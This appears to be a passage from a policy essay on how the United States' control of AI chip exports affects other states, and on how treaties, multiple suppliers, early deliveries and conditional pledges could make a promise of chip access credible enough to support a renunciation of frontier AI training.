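These events may show that access to chips gives a supplier great power over other states. The United Arab Emirates agreed to match its own data centres with investment in America. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Another Malaysian minister promised to comply with the new American rule after it came out. The disclosures would also help inspectors check a renunciation pledge.

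Buyers had few alternatives to American chips. Huawei could supply far less computing power than Nvidia, and in May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq. A country that bought Chinese chips as insurance against an American cut-off could therefore face American penalties.

The other reading, which is stronger for a renunciation pledge, is that terms rewritten so often cannot support a permanent promise. If chips fail to arrive, a government can fairly easily stop or reverse steps like the Emirati investment and the Malaysian disclosures. A state that gave up frontier training would find it harder to resume, because it would have lost researchers and fallen behind in the meantime.

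Unreliable supply also weakens the supplier's leverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that access to chips is worth 100 units a year to a state, and that the state has an 80 per cent chance of losing access if it cheats and a 10 per cent chance if it stays honest, because the supplier may cut it off for reasons of its own. Cheating then adds 70 units to the state's expected loss. If the risk to an honest state rises to 40 per cent, cheating adds only 40 units, so the threat to withhold chips deters much less even though the chips are worth as much as before.

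There are good replies to this pessimism. The largest change, in May 2025, gave most buyers better terms, and a new president had taken office since BIS announced the caps. No state had pledged to renounce frontier AI development, so Washington never broke a promise to a state that had done so. The restrictions of November 2026 also had the consistent purpose of keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies, so a government that stopped smuggling might reasonably hope for steadier treatment.

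These replies justify some confidence that a cooperative state could usually buy chips. But later presidents could have other priorities, as the change of 2025 showed, so the replies do not support a promise with no end date.

Owning chips also gave a state more time to respond to a change of policy than relying on hosted models did. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 on the day the order arrived. Nobody switched off the chips already running in Malaysia or the Emirates, although a data centre serving many Chinese customers had 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future deliveries. A state that pledged restraint in return for hosted models alone would therefore have the least protection if policy changed.

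### What would make a supplier's promise credible

A treaty would be harder to change than a regulation. It could fix quantities and delivery dates, list the grounds on which a supplier may stop deliveries, and require notice. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. That approval would be difficult to get but would show support beyond one administration. A country could still withdraw, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

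The wording on national security would matter most. The government cited national security for its June 2026 order, and an agreement that let a supplier suspend access whenever it did so would have allowed that order. A better clause could permit an emergency suspension of, say, 30 days, after which the supplier would have to restore access, provide an equivalent model or persuade other members that the danger was real. It should also state what happens if the supplier does none of these, since the signatories of the Budapest Memorandum promised little more than to consult.

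Having several suppliers would help more with models than with chips. A ministry can keep a second company's model ready, or an open-weight model on its own machines, and switch within hours. Chips offer less choice than the number of sellers suggests, because American export rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. A buyer that turned from Nvidia to another company might still need permission from BIS. Real diversity would require a government other than that of the United States to have final authority over some of the supply. At present that mostly means China, and a state that buys from China could lose its American deliveries.

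Chips delivered in advance are the most dependable reward because they are hard to take back, but they also shorten breakout time. Suppliers could reduce that danger by restricting early deliveries to chips with networking limits. A state with two years' supply of these chips could keep its hospitals and ministries running through a long dispute. Its stock would gradually become outdated, so both sides would still have a reason to settle.

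Investment can also support a promise of access if it gives the country making the promise something to lose. The Emirati commitment to finance data centres in America puts Emirati money within reach of American courts and regulators, which makes the Emirates more careful but does little to restrain the American government. American-owned data centres in Abu Dhabi protect the Emirates more, because a cut-off would also hurt the American companies that run them. This protection is only partial. The government issued its order against Anthropic even though the American company lost its newest product for weeks as a result.

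The simplest safeguard would be to make the pledge last only as long as the supply. If deliveries or model access stopped for more than an agreed period, without a finding that the state had cheated, the state would be free to train above the limit. A supplier that broke its commitment would therefore risk creating a new competitor. A state that already owned a large stock of chips could use this freedom within months, but a state with few chips would gain almost nothing from it, because the supplier would have stopped selling the hardware it needed. Early deliveries would matter more to that state than the right to withdraw.
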